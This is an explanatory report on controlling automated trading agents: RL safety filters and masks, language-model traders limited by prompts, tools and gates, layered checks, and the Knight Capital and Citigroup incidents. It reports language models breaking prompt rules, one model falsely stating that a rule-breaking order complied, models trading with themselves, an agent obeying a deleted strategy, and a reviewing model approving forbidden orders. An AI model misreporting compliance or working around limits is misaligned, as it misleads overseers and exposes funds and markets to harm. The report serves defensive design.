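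Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or obstacles. Before each action, one of their filters checked that the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each task. Its final score matched that of unfiltered agents on one task and exceeded it on the other. A learned filter, which could make mistakes, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

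The proof concerns total long-run reward and does not limit how long training takes or how many orders the filter refuses along the way. The agent that divides its time between holding and blocked purchases satisfies the theorem because it earns as much as one that always holds. A fund that wants fewer rejections has to penalize them in the reward or keep the agent from sending those orders.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence* that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't carry over directly when opponents adapt to its behavior. They extend it to two-player zero-sum games in which both players commit to safe actions, and robots trained this way did well in a simulated touchdown game. The extension doesn't cover a stock market, which has thousands of participants with different limits, some of whom may profit from recognizing that an agent has reached its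 limit.

### Ways to reduce repeated rejections

The easiest improvement is to give the agent more information. Its observations could include the unused part of the broker's exposure limit, its open orders, the outcome of its last order and any informative reason code. The policy could then distinguish a rejected order from one that is still waiting.

This information doesn't help a frozen policy that has no inputs for it, so the fund would have to retrain the policy. Even then, the policy would learn to prefer holding to a blocked order only if rejections also affected its reward. The experiments described here did not test this remedy by itself, so its benefit for a trader is still an inference.

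Penalizing a policy for each rejected order gives it a reason to avoid sending such orders, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a simulated robot to reach the correct button while a safety system could stop it. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot prioritized avoiding interventions over its task and performed the task badly.

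The same thing can happen to a trading agent if some rejections are hard to predict. Suppose the broker accepts a type of order 95% of the time, and an accepted order earns $20 on average. With a $10 penalty for each rejection, sending the order is worth 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $10, or $18.50. With a $500 penalty it is worth −$6, and the agent would learn to stop sending a profitable order.

A penalty can instead grow with the size of the correction, so that an order slightly over the limit is penalized less than one far beyond it. This also gives the critic's value estimates a slope where they would otherwise be flat. In the drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, this kind of penalty worked better than a fixed one.

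Markgraf and colleagues had mixed results with penalties. In the external version, their strongest penalty cut corrections on the drone task from 194 per episode to 46 and improved the score. On the navigation task, the same setting increased corrections from 84 to 97 and worsened the score. The best route there runs close to the obstacles, so safety and performance conflict. A trader that makes most of its money near its exposure limit may face a similar conflict.

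Training with a simulated gateway gives the policy the experience with rejected orders that a frozen policy lacks. The simulator has to reproduce the broker's checks, including how the broker counts open orders. It should also vary the thresholds during training and show the agent their current values, since the broker may change them. But with simulation alone, the agent still earns the same reward for holding as for attempting a blocked purchase, so simulation works best with a penalty for blocked orders.

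Training behind a gateway can also make the agent depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from drones that had trained with it. When training used the smallest penalty for corrections, the drones' score fell from 213 to 11. With a penalty 100 times larger, it stayed at 211, although the drones still broke some limits. A trading agent could face the same problem if the fund moved it from the $125,000 limit to a broker with a much higher one. The agent that sends blocked purchases at half of its steps would then have those purchases go through.

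A mask or another correction before the gateway prevents most rejections directly. Thumm and colleagues placed such a correction in front of the safety system for a robot arm working near a person. When an action was likely to trigger the safety system, the correction either replaced it with another action that passed the check or moved it to a nearby one. The safety system's interventions fell from 2.5% of steps to about 0.25%. Replacing actions did not reduce performance in that task, and moving them to nearby ones reduced it only slightly. In a simpler navigation benchmark, replacement was less effective because its random search often failed to find an acceptable action.

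For the example trader, a mask that calculates the broker's exposure limit would remove "buy 1,000" whenever the purchase would exceed it. The fund should train the policy with that mask, not just add it afterwards. The frozen policy gives the blocked purchase a probability of 0.98. If holding and selling 1,000 shares have 0.01 each, the mask raises both to 0.50. The agent would then sell half its position at every second step on average, because of a small probability that hardly mattered before.

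Some rejections will remain, because the mask can't cover limits that depend on information only the broker has. The fund's software can still stop the loop by updating the mask after each rejection. After the broker refuses "buy 1,000," the software removes that action until the position, the price or the broker's limit changes enough that the order might be accepted, or until a set time has passed. It should be more cautious about removing sales, since the agent may urgently need to reduce its position. If the policy is frozen, the software should also substitute "hold" for the removed action, to avoid inflating the probabilities of the remaining actions. The agent would then send one rejected order instead of 49.

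## Language-model traders: instructions, order tools and external gates

A fund that trained its own agent can add a mask to the network and retrain it, but a fund whose agent runs on a general language model usually can't. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trained the model, and the fund only exchanges text with it. Neither the fund nor its broker can change the scores behind the model's choices or train it under the fund's limits.

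The fund still controls which tools the model can use and the text it reads, called the prompt. The prompt contains instructions, prices, news and the state of the account. A tool is a function that the fund's software runs at the model's request, such as one that places an order. The fund can put its cap of 2,000 shares in the prompt, in the order tool, or in a gate, which is a check behind the tool. Suppose the agent already holds 2,000 shares and the model favors buying 1,000 more.

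| Where the cap sits | What happens | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model usually holds, but if it asks to buy, the order goes out | Instruction |
| Order tool | The tool offers only "hold" and the two sales, so no purchase order can exist | In-policy limit |
| Gate behind the tool | The model asks to buy, and the gate rejects the order | External limit |

"Inside" therefore has a narrower meaning here than it did for a trained network. The limit restricts only the orders the model can express and does not change its preferences.

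### When an order tool works like a mask

A tool works like a mask if it offers the model a list of allowed actions that the software recomputes at each step. The software can build an order only from that list, whatever text the model writes. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a survey of options-trading agents, describes a stricter design, alpaca-options-agent. Its software checks each candidate trade first, and the model's only power is to decline a trade that has passed.

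Other tools let the model fill in the stock and the quantity, then check the order. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, used such a tool to test language models on historical Chinese stock prices. The model had to submit its orders in a fixed format. If an order broke the format or a trading constraint, the model could try again up to three times. If those attempts also failed, the software made no trade. The check is part of the tool, but it counts as an external limit because it rejects a forbidden order only after the model has chosen it.

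Retries are more useful for a language model than for the frozen policy of the previous section, which kept sending the same blocked order. A language model can use the reason for a rejection to change its next order without retraining. It may still fail to produce an allowed order, so the order tool needs a default such as "no trade."

A tool limit also works only if the agent has no other route to the broker. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of models trading on prediction markets, limited agents to approved tools for trading, web searches and notes, plus market searches on one of the two platforms. The agents had no general access to a computer, where a model might have found another way to send orders.

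Leaving an instrument out of the prompt restricts an agent much less than removing it from the order tool. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied two groups of cryptocurrency agents that customers had configured. In one group, the software gave each agent a list of the three contracts that had gained most, the three that had lost most and the three that had traded most. The list strongly influenced the agents' choices, but they could still trade every other contract. They opened 46.5% of their positions in listed contracts, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. They chose the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not.

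### How often models break rules in the prompt

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how language models trade when the prompt states the market's rules. Each session gave a model $100,000 and one stock to trade, with three decisions a day for ten simulated days. A separate program checked every order. The stock jumped about 15% on one day and fell about 15% on another, to test rules such as a 10% daily price band.

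The program rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Some of these orders failed for ordinary reasons such as too little cash. Orders rejected for breaking market rules made up 8.0%, 11.5% and 11.8% of each model's total, respectively.

In an earlier session, a DeepSeek model correctly noted that the stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band." It still tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with every rule.

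The prompts in the main test left out some facts that the program used, such as how many shares the agent had bought that day and could not yet resell. These omissions probably explain few of the rejections, because the rejection rates were still 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude Fable when the prompts included the missing facts. Astra's rate is low partly because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, each of which counted as zero rejections.

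Other parts of the prompt can also weaken the rule's effect. Astra's rejection rate was 14.6% when the prompt specified an aggressive trading style and 3.2% when it specified a conservative one. The two sets of sessions used different price paths, so the style may not account for the whole difference.

Asking the model to work through the risk first may not help either. In one of Barton and colleagues' groups, the agents traded with borrowed money, so the exchange would liquidate (forcibly close) a position if the price moved too far against it. The agents stated the distance to that liquidation price in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. They chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated it. When they did, the exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions, compared with 1.2% when they didn't. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they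 were about to trade aggressively, so the comparison can't show that stating it did harm. Most of the accounts used simulated money.

The same study found two ways a customer can lose track of which rules apply. Customers in both groups set sliders for trading frequency and risk, and could also write a strategy in words. The frequency slider looked the same to both groups, but in the first it kept trading within bounds even when the written strategy called for more, while in the second the written strategy often overrode it. An agent may also keep following a written rule after the customer deletes it. One agent took 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had already deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

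### The claim that models ignore risk guidance

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that risk limits belong in deterministic code outside the prompt. Such limits still apply when the model is confident and wrong, and every rejection comes with a reason that people can check later. Their prediction-market agent has caps on each trade, total exposure and related bets, and it stops opening positions after large losses.

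As evidence, they write that the models in *Prediction Arena* "frequently ignored" the risk guidance in their prompts, but the original paper doesn't report this. Zhang and colleagues gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the Kalshi exchange for 57 days. The prompts included guidance on how much to bet, while code capped each market at 15% of the account and blocked trades the agent could not afford. All six models lost between 16% and 31% of their money, but the study didn't measure whether they followed the guidance. A model that sizes its bets as instructed will still lose money if its forecasts are bad, and the paper attributes much of the loss to poor forecasts, mostly of the weather.

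The trading result in *Beyond Forecasting* doesn't show that prompt rules are unreliable either. When the researchers replayed one set of forecasts, the agent's rules turned a 10.7% loss into a 15.9% gain, but those rules changed which bets the agent chose and how large they were. No version of the test put the same limits in the prompt for comparison. The claim is sound, but the evidence for it comes from tests like that of Luo and colleagues, in which a program checked each order against the rules.

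### A reminder and a gate on the same task

An agent can trade with itself if it sends an order while it has one waiting on the opposite side. Suppose the example agent has an order waiting to buy 100 shares at $50, and the model then sends an order to sell 100 at $50. If the two orders match, the agent's position doesn't change, so a position cap can't catch the trade, but other traders see activity with no real buyer behind it. Doing this deliberately is a form of manipulation called wash trading.

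*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models do this while carrying out legitimate tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in simulated 12-minute sessions. Once a minute, the model received the current orders in the market, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejection, then replied with new orders. One task was to buy 40 lots cheaply, and the other was to act as a market maker while holding no more than 30 lots.

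Some prompts added a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and some sessions had a gate. The stricter of two gates rejected any order that

- would trade with one of the agent's own orders,
- was larger than twice the usual quantity at the best price,
- would put the agent's orders at a third price level on one side, or
- would bring its waiting orders on one side to more than twice that usual quantity.

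Even the sessions without a gate had a limit on the agent's total position.

Neither model traded with itself in the buying task. The table shows the market-making sessions. "Lots" is the average of the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, so it measures how well the agent served both sides of the market.

| Prompt and gate | Sonnet: sessions with a self-trade | Sonnet: lots | Haiku: sessions with a self-trade | Haiku: lots |
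|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only, no gate | 10 of 30 | 22.9 | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Reminder, no gate | 2 of 30 | 20.4 | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
| Task only, stricter gate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Reminder, stricter gate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the gate rejects exactly the orders that would cause a self-trade. Sonnet still submitted 16 such orders, so a fund that looked only at completed trades would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped making the mistake.

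When Nandi and colleagues compared matching sessions, Sonnet traded 3.2 fewer lots per session with the gate than without it, a drop of about 15%. Most of that drop probably had nothing to do with self-trading, since 63 of the gate's 89 rejections were for quoting at too many price levels. Another 16 were for self-trades, 9 for the cap on waiting orders and one for some other reason. A gate that checked only for self-trades would probably have reduced trading much less, but the researchers did not test one.

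The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-trades without a detectable loss of trading. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which did not detectably reduce its self-trades but did reduce its trading by 2.8 lots per session. Because the same sentence affected two models from one company so differently, a fund that switches models would have to test its instructions again, whereas the gate's rule against self-trades works the same way for any model. The study used only one wording of the reminder and short simulated sessions, so a different sentence might have done better or worse.

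### Gates the agent can clear itself

A gate is a hard limit only if the agent can't open it. Some systems require confirmation before they send an order but let the agent provide it. Others have a check that the agent can switch off. These are soft blocks that don't require a person's approval. They can still catch an accidental mistake, because the model checks the order again, but a model that is confident in a wrong order will confirm it.

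If a gate blocks an order and the agent can't override it, releasing the order requires access the agent doesn't have, which a person with a separate login or the broker's own system might have. A fixed limit with no override is simpler.

Replacing the person with a second language model doesn't make the gate hard. Luo and colleagues asked models to review 256 recorded orders, half of which the checking program had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 rejected orders when given the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it could also read the trader's explanation. Telling it to check each rule explicitly reduced the 19 to 2, but a numerical check would have stopped those two as well.

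### What options-trading agents enforce

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 survey shows how common these controls are. They searched public code, research papers and brokers' documentation, and scored 26 systems that use language models to trade options. Eight of the systems were brokers' own interfaces for agents. They gave a safeguard full marks only if something outside the model enforced it.

Of the 26 systems, 22 could place orders, and 10 of those had a pre-trade limit outside the model. The ten include systems in which a person must confirm every order. These limits were rarest in the systems with the most users:

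| Systems that can place orders | Number | With a pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces | 8 | 3 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars on GitHub | 7 | 1 |
| Less popular open-source projects | 7 | 6 |

The last row overstates how careful small projects are, because Wang and Saxena picked the projects in it for their variety of design. The first two rows cover every system of their kind that Wang and Saxena found.

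Seventeen of the 26 systems could trade without a person approving each order. Ten of these had no confirmation step, and the other seven had one that the agent could clear, that was off by default, or that a setting could disable. Only three systems required a person to approve every order in every configuration.

Many of the other safeguards were instructions to the model. The popular trading platform lumibot received partial marks on 17 of the 18 safeguards, nearly all for rules that the model was supposed to follow or settings that the user could turn on. None of the 26 systems checked its market data against an independent source, so a wrong price could distort both the model's decisions and any limit that relied on that price.

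Options also show why a limit on order size may not limit the loss. A put option obliges its seller to buy 100 shares at a fixed price if the holder demands it. In one of the survey's examples, a trader sells a put with a fixed price of $100, buys another with a fixed price of $95 as protection, and collects a net $1 a share. The most the trader can lose is ($100 − $95 − $1) × 100, or $400. A limit of one contract per order still allows the trade if the agent leaves out the protective put, but the loss can then reach ($100 − $1) × 100, or $9,900.

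A better gate would calculate the largest possible loss and reject the order if that loss exceeds a set amount. Only 4 of the 22 systems did this. Thirteen could take positions with no maximum loss, such as selling call options (promises to sell shares at a fixed price) on shares they didn't own. Four of those thirteen had a pre-trade limit.

The scores are based on each system's documented design, so they are too low for systems with undocumented safeguards and too high where a user had switched a safeguard off. One researcher assigned the scores with help from language models, and no second person scored the systems independently.

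### Proving each order in Lean

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie and Rashi, 2026) proposes a gate that uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Compliance staff write the limits in English. Aristotle, an AI model from Harmonic, translates them into Lean, and the software stores the result.

When the agent proposes an order, the gate turns it into a statement to prove. For the example agent's cap, the statement would be

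shares held + open purchases + new purchase ≤ 2,000

If the agent holds 1,000 shares and orders 1,000 more, the statement to prove is 1,000 + 0 + 1,000 ≤ 2,000. Lean can prove this, so the gate sends the order. If the agent already holds 2,000, no proof exists and the gate blocks the order. The gate also blocks any order it can't find a proof for, including some that may be allowed. This is an external limit because the model has already chosen the order.

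Lean can guarantee that an order satisfies the stored limit, but not that the stored limit is the one the staff intended. Rashie and Rashi's sample rule forbids trades "exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Suppose a firm starts the day with $500,000, has spent $300,000, and now wants to buy $50,000 of stock. If "available" means the capital at the start of the day, the limit is $50,000 and the order passes. If it means what remains, the limit is $20,000 and the order fails. The rule might also apply to the day's trades in total, in which case the firm is already far over. All three versions are valid Lean, and the gate would enforce whichever one was stored. Rashie and Rashi call the translation step the system's main vulnerability, mostly because someone might manipulate it, but an ambiguous rule can cause the same damage by accident.

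Rashie and Rashi describe the limits stored in the software as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If two axioms contradict each other, any statement follows from them, including one that approves a forbidden order.

Rashie and Rashi claim that the system directly satisfies the Market Access Rule. They argue that a broker using a probabilistic filter lacks the "direct and exclusive control" the rule requires, because the filter might let a bad order through, whereas a Lean proof guarantees that it won't. They misread the phrase, which concerns who controls the checks. Even if a fund ran a flawless Lean gate, its broker would still need its own checks. The rule also asks for controls that are "reasonably designed," a lower standard than mathematical certainty.

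Even if the broker ran the gate itself, the proof would cover only part of the rule. The broker would still have to write checks for duplicate orders and restricted securities, control who can use its systems, and send trade reports to its surveillance staff. It would also need correct data, because if a trade report arrives late, Lean can approve an order that breaks the cap, as the mask did in the earlier example.

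A broker could use Lean for some of its gateway checks. For a single cap, though, an ordinary line of code that compares two numbers is just as deterministic and much easier to review. Lean could be more useful where many limits interact, provided people who understand both the rules and the code check the translation before the gate uses it.

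## Combining the layers and testing whether they fail together

A fund can put a mask inside its policy and a checker behind it, and the broker and the exchange will still inspect the orders that reach them. Engineers call this defense in depth. A bad order gets through only if every layer misses it, so each extra layer should make that less likely, but it helps less if the layers tend to miss the same orders.

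### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose the fund's order checker misses 1 bad order in 100, and so does the broker's gateway. If they fail independently, 1 bad order in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) gets past both.

Now suppose a tenth of each check's failures have a cause that disables the other check too. Nuclear engineers studied this problem early, because one maintenance mistake can disable a pump and its backup. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* describes a simple way to calculate the effect, the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into an independent part and a shared part. For two checks, this gives

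P(both miss) = ((1 − β)q)² + βq

where q is the probability that one check misses a bad order, and β is the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause. With q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the result is 0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. The shared part contributes 0.001 of that total, so it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the risk.

| Failures with a shared cause (β) | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
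|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 30% | 1 in 328 | 1 in 333 |

With shared failures at 10%, adding a third check barely lowers the chance that all the checks fail together. The fund would lower that chance far more by keeping two checks and cutting shared failures to 1%.

The model assumes that a shared cause disables every check at once. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, this makes its estimates only slightly pessimistic for up to three or four components, but more so beyond that. The formula also assumes that the checks are about equally reliable. For unequal components, Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes using the geometric mean of their failure rates, but warns that the result can be unrealistic if the rates differ widely. Suppose one check misses 1 order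 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean is 1 in 1,000, and the formula then gives about 1 in 9,920 for both missing the same order, which is impossible because the better check misses only 1 in 10,000.

The 10% is an illustration, not a measurement of trading systems. Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, produces values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals. They add that the checklist's scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Those devices differ from trading software, where one bug can affect every order of a certain kind. If a position record is wrong all morning, so is every check that uses it, and an agent can send hundreds of bad orders in that time. The odds for a single order therefore don't show how many bad orders may get through together.

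### What trading checks have in common

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several components to that cause. If a late trade report causes errors in both the mask and the checker, the late report is the root cause, and their use of the same position record is the coupling factor. The fund can make reports more reliable or give the checker a separate record.

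A second record could come from drop copies, which are reports of completed trades that exchanges send to trading firms and brokers. The checker would add up these reports instead of using the agent's own record. But the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) found that some exchanges sent drop copies within microseconds, while others sent them hours later or at the end of the day. If the two records disagree, the checker can use the larger position when it judges a purchase.

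A shared price feed causes a similar problem for dollar limits. Suppose the fund and the broker use the same vendor, whose price for a stock is stuck at $50 while the stock trades at $60. Both would value 2,500 shares at $125,000, although they are worth $150,000.

Separate data won't help if both checks load their limits from one configuration file. A typing error that turns 2,000 shares into 20,000 would raise both limits at once. The fund could have a different person enter each limit, and could prevent its software from starting if the two figures differ by more than the intended gap.

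People can also cause both layers to fail together. If one team writes the mask and the checker, it may forget to count open orders in both. Two separate teams can make the same mistake if they work from the same faulty specification.

Staggering the work can reduce this risk. In an example from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a plant services three pumps a month apart and tests each one a month after its service. The test will probably reveal a mistake on the first pump before anyone repeats it on the third. A trading firm could likewise update the mask, test it, and update the checker a week later.

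### Making the policy's limit bind first

To avoid repeated rejections, the agent should normally reach its own cap before anyone else's limit. This requires a gap between the limits, because the mask and the broker may not count the same shares.

Suppose the fund's software shows a position of 1,000 shares, so the mask allows the agent to buy 1,000 more. But the agent has already sent six buy orders for 100 shares each that haven't been acknowledged. The broker counts those 600 shares, while the mask doesn't. If the agent draws "buy 1,000", its position could reach 2,600 shares, worth $130,000 at $50 each. The broker's limit is $125,000, so it rejects the order.

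The cap of 2,000 shares is worth $100,000, which leaves a gap of $25,000, or 500 shares. The missing orders came to 600. To keep the agent from reaching the broker's limit in normal operation, the limits must satisfy

B ≥ (C + U) × P × (1 + r)

Here B is the broker's limit in dollars, C is the agent's cap in shares, and P is the current price. U is the largest number of shares the mask may fail to count, and r is the largest price rise the fund wants to allow for before it recalculates the cap. The gap is B − C × P.

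With U at 600 and no price rise, B must be at least $130,000. If the fund allows for a 5% rise, B must be at least 2,600 × $52.50, or $136,500, which makes the minimum gap $36,500. If the broker won't raise its $125,000 limit, the fund can lower its cap instead. At $52.50, $125,000 buys 2,380 shares. Subtracting 600 leaves 1,780, so an agent that trades in lots of 100 shares would need a cap of 1,700.

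U depends on how fast the agent trades and how late the reports can be. An agent that decides every ten seconds can send six orders during a one-minute delay. If each order is for 100 shares, they total 600. If each is for 1,000, the mask would allow all six because it would still show 1,000 shares held, and the total of 6,000 would be more than any sensible gap could cover.

A better solution is to count each buy order as soon as the software sends it, without waiting for an acknowledgement. The software removes the order from the count only if it expires or is rejected or cancelled. If a message reporting one of these events gets lost, the agent buys too little rather than too much. For sales, the mask should count only shares the agent owns, minus any it is already trying to sell.

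U then has to cover only less common errors, such as a manual trade that someone forgot to record. If the fund allows for 200 shares of such errors and a 5% price rise, it needs a broker limit of 2,200 × $52.50, or $115,500, so the existing $125,000 is enough. A much wider gap would be a mistake, because the broker's limit also determines how much a runaway agent can buy.

Price limits are harder to put in order because their reference prices differ. The example broker rejects prices more than 3% from the current quote, while the exchange's band extends 5% from a five-minute average. Even when every system is working correctly, the exchange's limit can be the stricter one if the quote rises quickly. For example, if the quote reaches $52 while the exchange's reference price is still $50, the broker accepts bids up to $53.56, but the exchange's upper limit is $52.50.

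### When a rejection is evidence of a fault

For the unmasked agent in an earlier section, rejections were a normal result of its training. An agent with a correct mask and a large enough gap should never receive an exposure rejection. If it does, the mask, the position record or one of the limits is probably wrong.

With a mask, an exposure rejection is much stronger evidence of a fault in the position record. Suppose, for illustration, that the record develops a fault on 1 day in 1,000, and half of those faults lead to an exposure rejection. If the agent has no mask and also gets such rejections on 20% of normal days, the chance that a day with a rejection has a fault is only about 1 in 400. If a mask reduces these rejections to 1 normal day in 2,000, for example when the broker has lowered its limit without telling the fund, the chance rises to about 1 in 2.

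A checker with its own limit, between the agent's and the broker's, can help to locate the fault:

| Layer | Limit at $50 | What it usually means if the layer stops a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 2,000 shares | The agent has reached its cap |
| Fund's checker, with a separate position record | 2,200 shares | The mask or its position record is wrong |
| Broker's gateway | 2,500 shares | The checker has failed too, or the broker has changed its limit |

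This works only for limits the mask is supposed to enforce. A price rejection may be harmless in a fast market, and so may an exposure rejection if the fund shares the broker's allowance with other customers.

After an unexplained exposure rejection, the fund's software should stop new purchases and compare its recorded position with the broker's. It should also compare them before selling, because an agent that owns fewer shares than its record shows could accidentally sell short. Removing the blocked action from the mask, the earlier remedy for repeated rejections, would hide the fault unless the software also alerted someone.

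### Testing each layer alone, then all of them together

To test a later layer, the tester has to bypass the earlier ones, because a working mask can hide a broken checker. Suppose a tester sets the agent's position to 2,000 shares, runs the whole system and sees no purchases, as intended. Because the mask stopped every purchase, the result would be the same if someone had switched off the checker or mistyped the broker's limit as $125 million.

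| Layer under test | What the testers bypass | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | All later checks | Set the position to 2,000 shares and draw 10,000 actions | No purchases |
| Fund's checker | Mask | Submit a purchase of 1,000 at 2,000 shares | Refusal |
| Broker's gateway | Mask and checker | Submit a purchase that would bring exposure to $130,000 | Refusal for exposure |
| Exchange's price band | Everything earlier | Submit a purchase at $53 | Refusal, or a new price of $52.50 |

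These tests belong in a test environment. The fund can run the first two itself, but it needs the broker's help with the third, and the broker or the exchange would have to run the fourth. Each layer also needs a test just inside its limit, since a checker that refuses every order would pass all the tests in the table.

Testing layers separately takes fewer tests than testing them together. A tester needs 299 varied test orders without a miss to show with 95% confidence that one check misses fewer than 1 bad order in 100, and about 30,000 to show directly that two checks together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the results of the separate tests gives 1 in 10,000 only if the checks fail independently, which separate tests cannot establish.

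To find out whether the layers fail together, testers need to break a shared input while every layer is running. They could freeze the price feed, delay the position reports or load a wrong configuration file, then record which checks still stop a bad order. If one missing feed disables two checks, the pair offers little more protection against that fault than a single check would.

Testing each system only on its own can leave serious gaps. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, criticizes Citigroup's London trading firm for testing its systems individually without testing how orders moved through several of them. Such a test could have revealed missing controls and data that changed between systems.

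### Knight Capital, August 2012

The next two incidents both involved several layers of controls and left a detailed record of what each layer did, though neither involved a learned policy.

On August 1, 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a large US broker-dealer, turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders on the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It ended up long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million.

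The router took each customer's order, known as the parent, and sent smaller child orders to the market until it had filled the parent. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed shares without testing whether Power Peg would still stop after filling an order.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the new orders arrived, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

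| Layer | What happened |
|---|---|
| Review of the new code's installation | Did not take place |
| Warning messages before the open | The system sent 97 e-mails, and nobody acted on them |
| Checks before the router | Did not cover the router's own errors |
| Price cap on parent orders | Did not apply to the 212 orders |
| Comparison of the router's output with its input | Did not exist |
| $2 million limit on the account that collected the shares | Had no connection to any automatic block |
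| Capital threshold for the whole firm | Had no connection to any automatic block |
| Position monitor | Displayed the growing positions but could not stop orders |

Knight had checks in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled orders internally. All three came before the router, so none of them could catch a fault in the router. A fourth check there would not have helped. The SEC concluded that Knight needed controls immediately before its orders left for the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The exchanges did not yet have their current price bands.

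Knight relied on staff to enforce the $2 million limit by watching a screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady rate over the 45 minutes, they would have increased by about $2.5 million a second, so a hard limit that blocked orders automatically could have acted within the first second. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits, but those did not count open orders.

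The e-mails began at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, after separate orders for early trading reached the router. They named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody should have been using Power Peg, so the e-mails were the same kind of signal as an exposure rejection for a masked agent. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the incident by including the e-mails in its monitoring.

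Knight's staff responded by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, while the router was still trading. This caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In its earlier reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router failed, although an accident in October 2011 had given it a reason to. One of its trading desks had used leftover test data to produce live quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not look more broadly at how the firm stopped erroneous orders.

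Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

A mask would not have prevented these losses, because the orders were valid and the fault arose after the customers had decided what to trade.

### Citigroup, May 2022

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to it:

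| Layer | What happened | Value stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Display of the basket's value | Showed −58 million | None |
| Hard blocks on individual stocks | Stopped 58 of the 349 orders | $248 billion |
| Soft warnings | The trader overrode them all | None |
| Final confirmation | Showed about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" | None |
| Entry to the trading algorithm | Refused 7 orders | $7 billion |
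| Checks during trading | Suspended 242 orders after they had begun to trade | $163 billion |
| Staff monitoring | Did not stop any orders | None |

The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 a.m. and canceled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after submitting it. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The firm lost $48 million, and several European stock indexes fell sharply for a few minutes.

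One missing price weakened two of the layers. The display multiplied the number of units by the index's previous closing price, but that price was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead of $7,684.40. The trader saw −58,000,000, recognized the expected number and continued without checking other fields on the screen that showed the correct value.

A warning for baskets worth more than $100 million did trigger, but it could not show the basket's value because market data was missing. It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." It appeared in a list of 711 warnings, of which the trader could see only 18 without scrolling, and one click overrode every soft warning.

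The software could have blocked any basket whose value it couldn't calculate, although this would also stop some valid orders when a feed fails.

The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket's value, but they checked each stock separately. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, about 34 times the intended value of the entire basket, so 349 orders could total $698 billion. The firm later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow about $87 billion in total.

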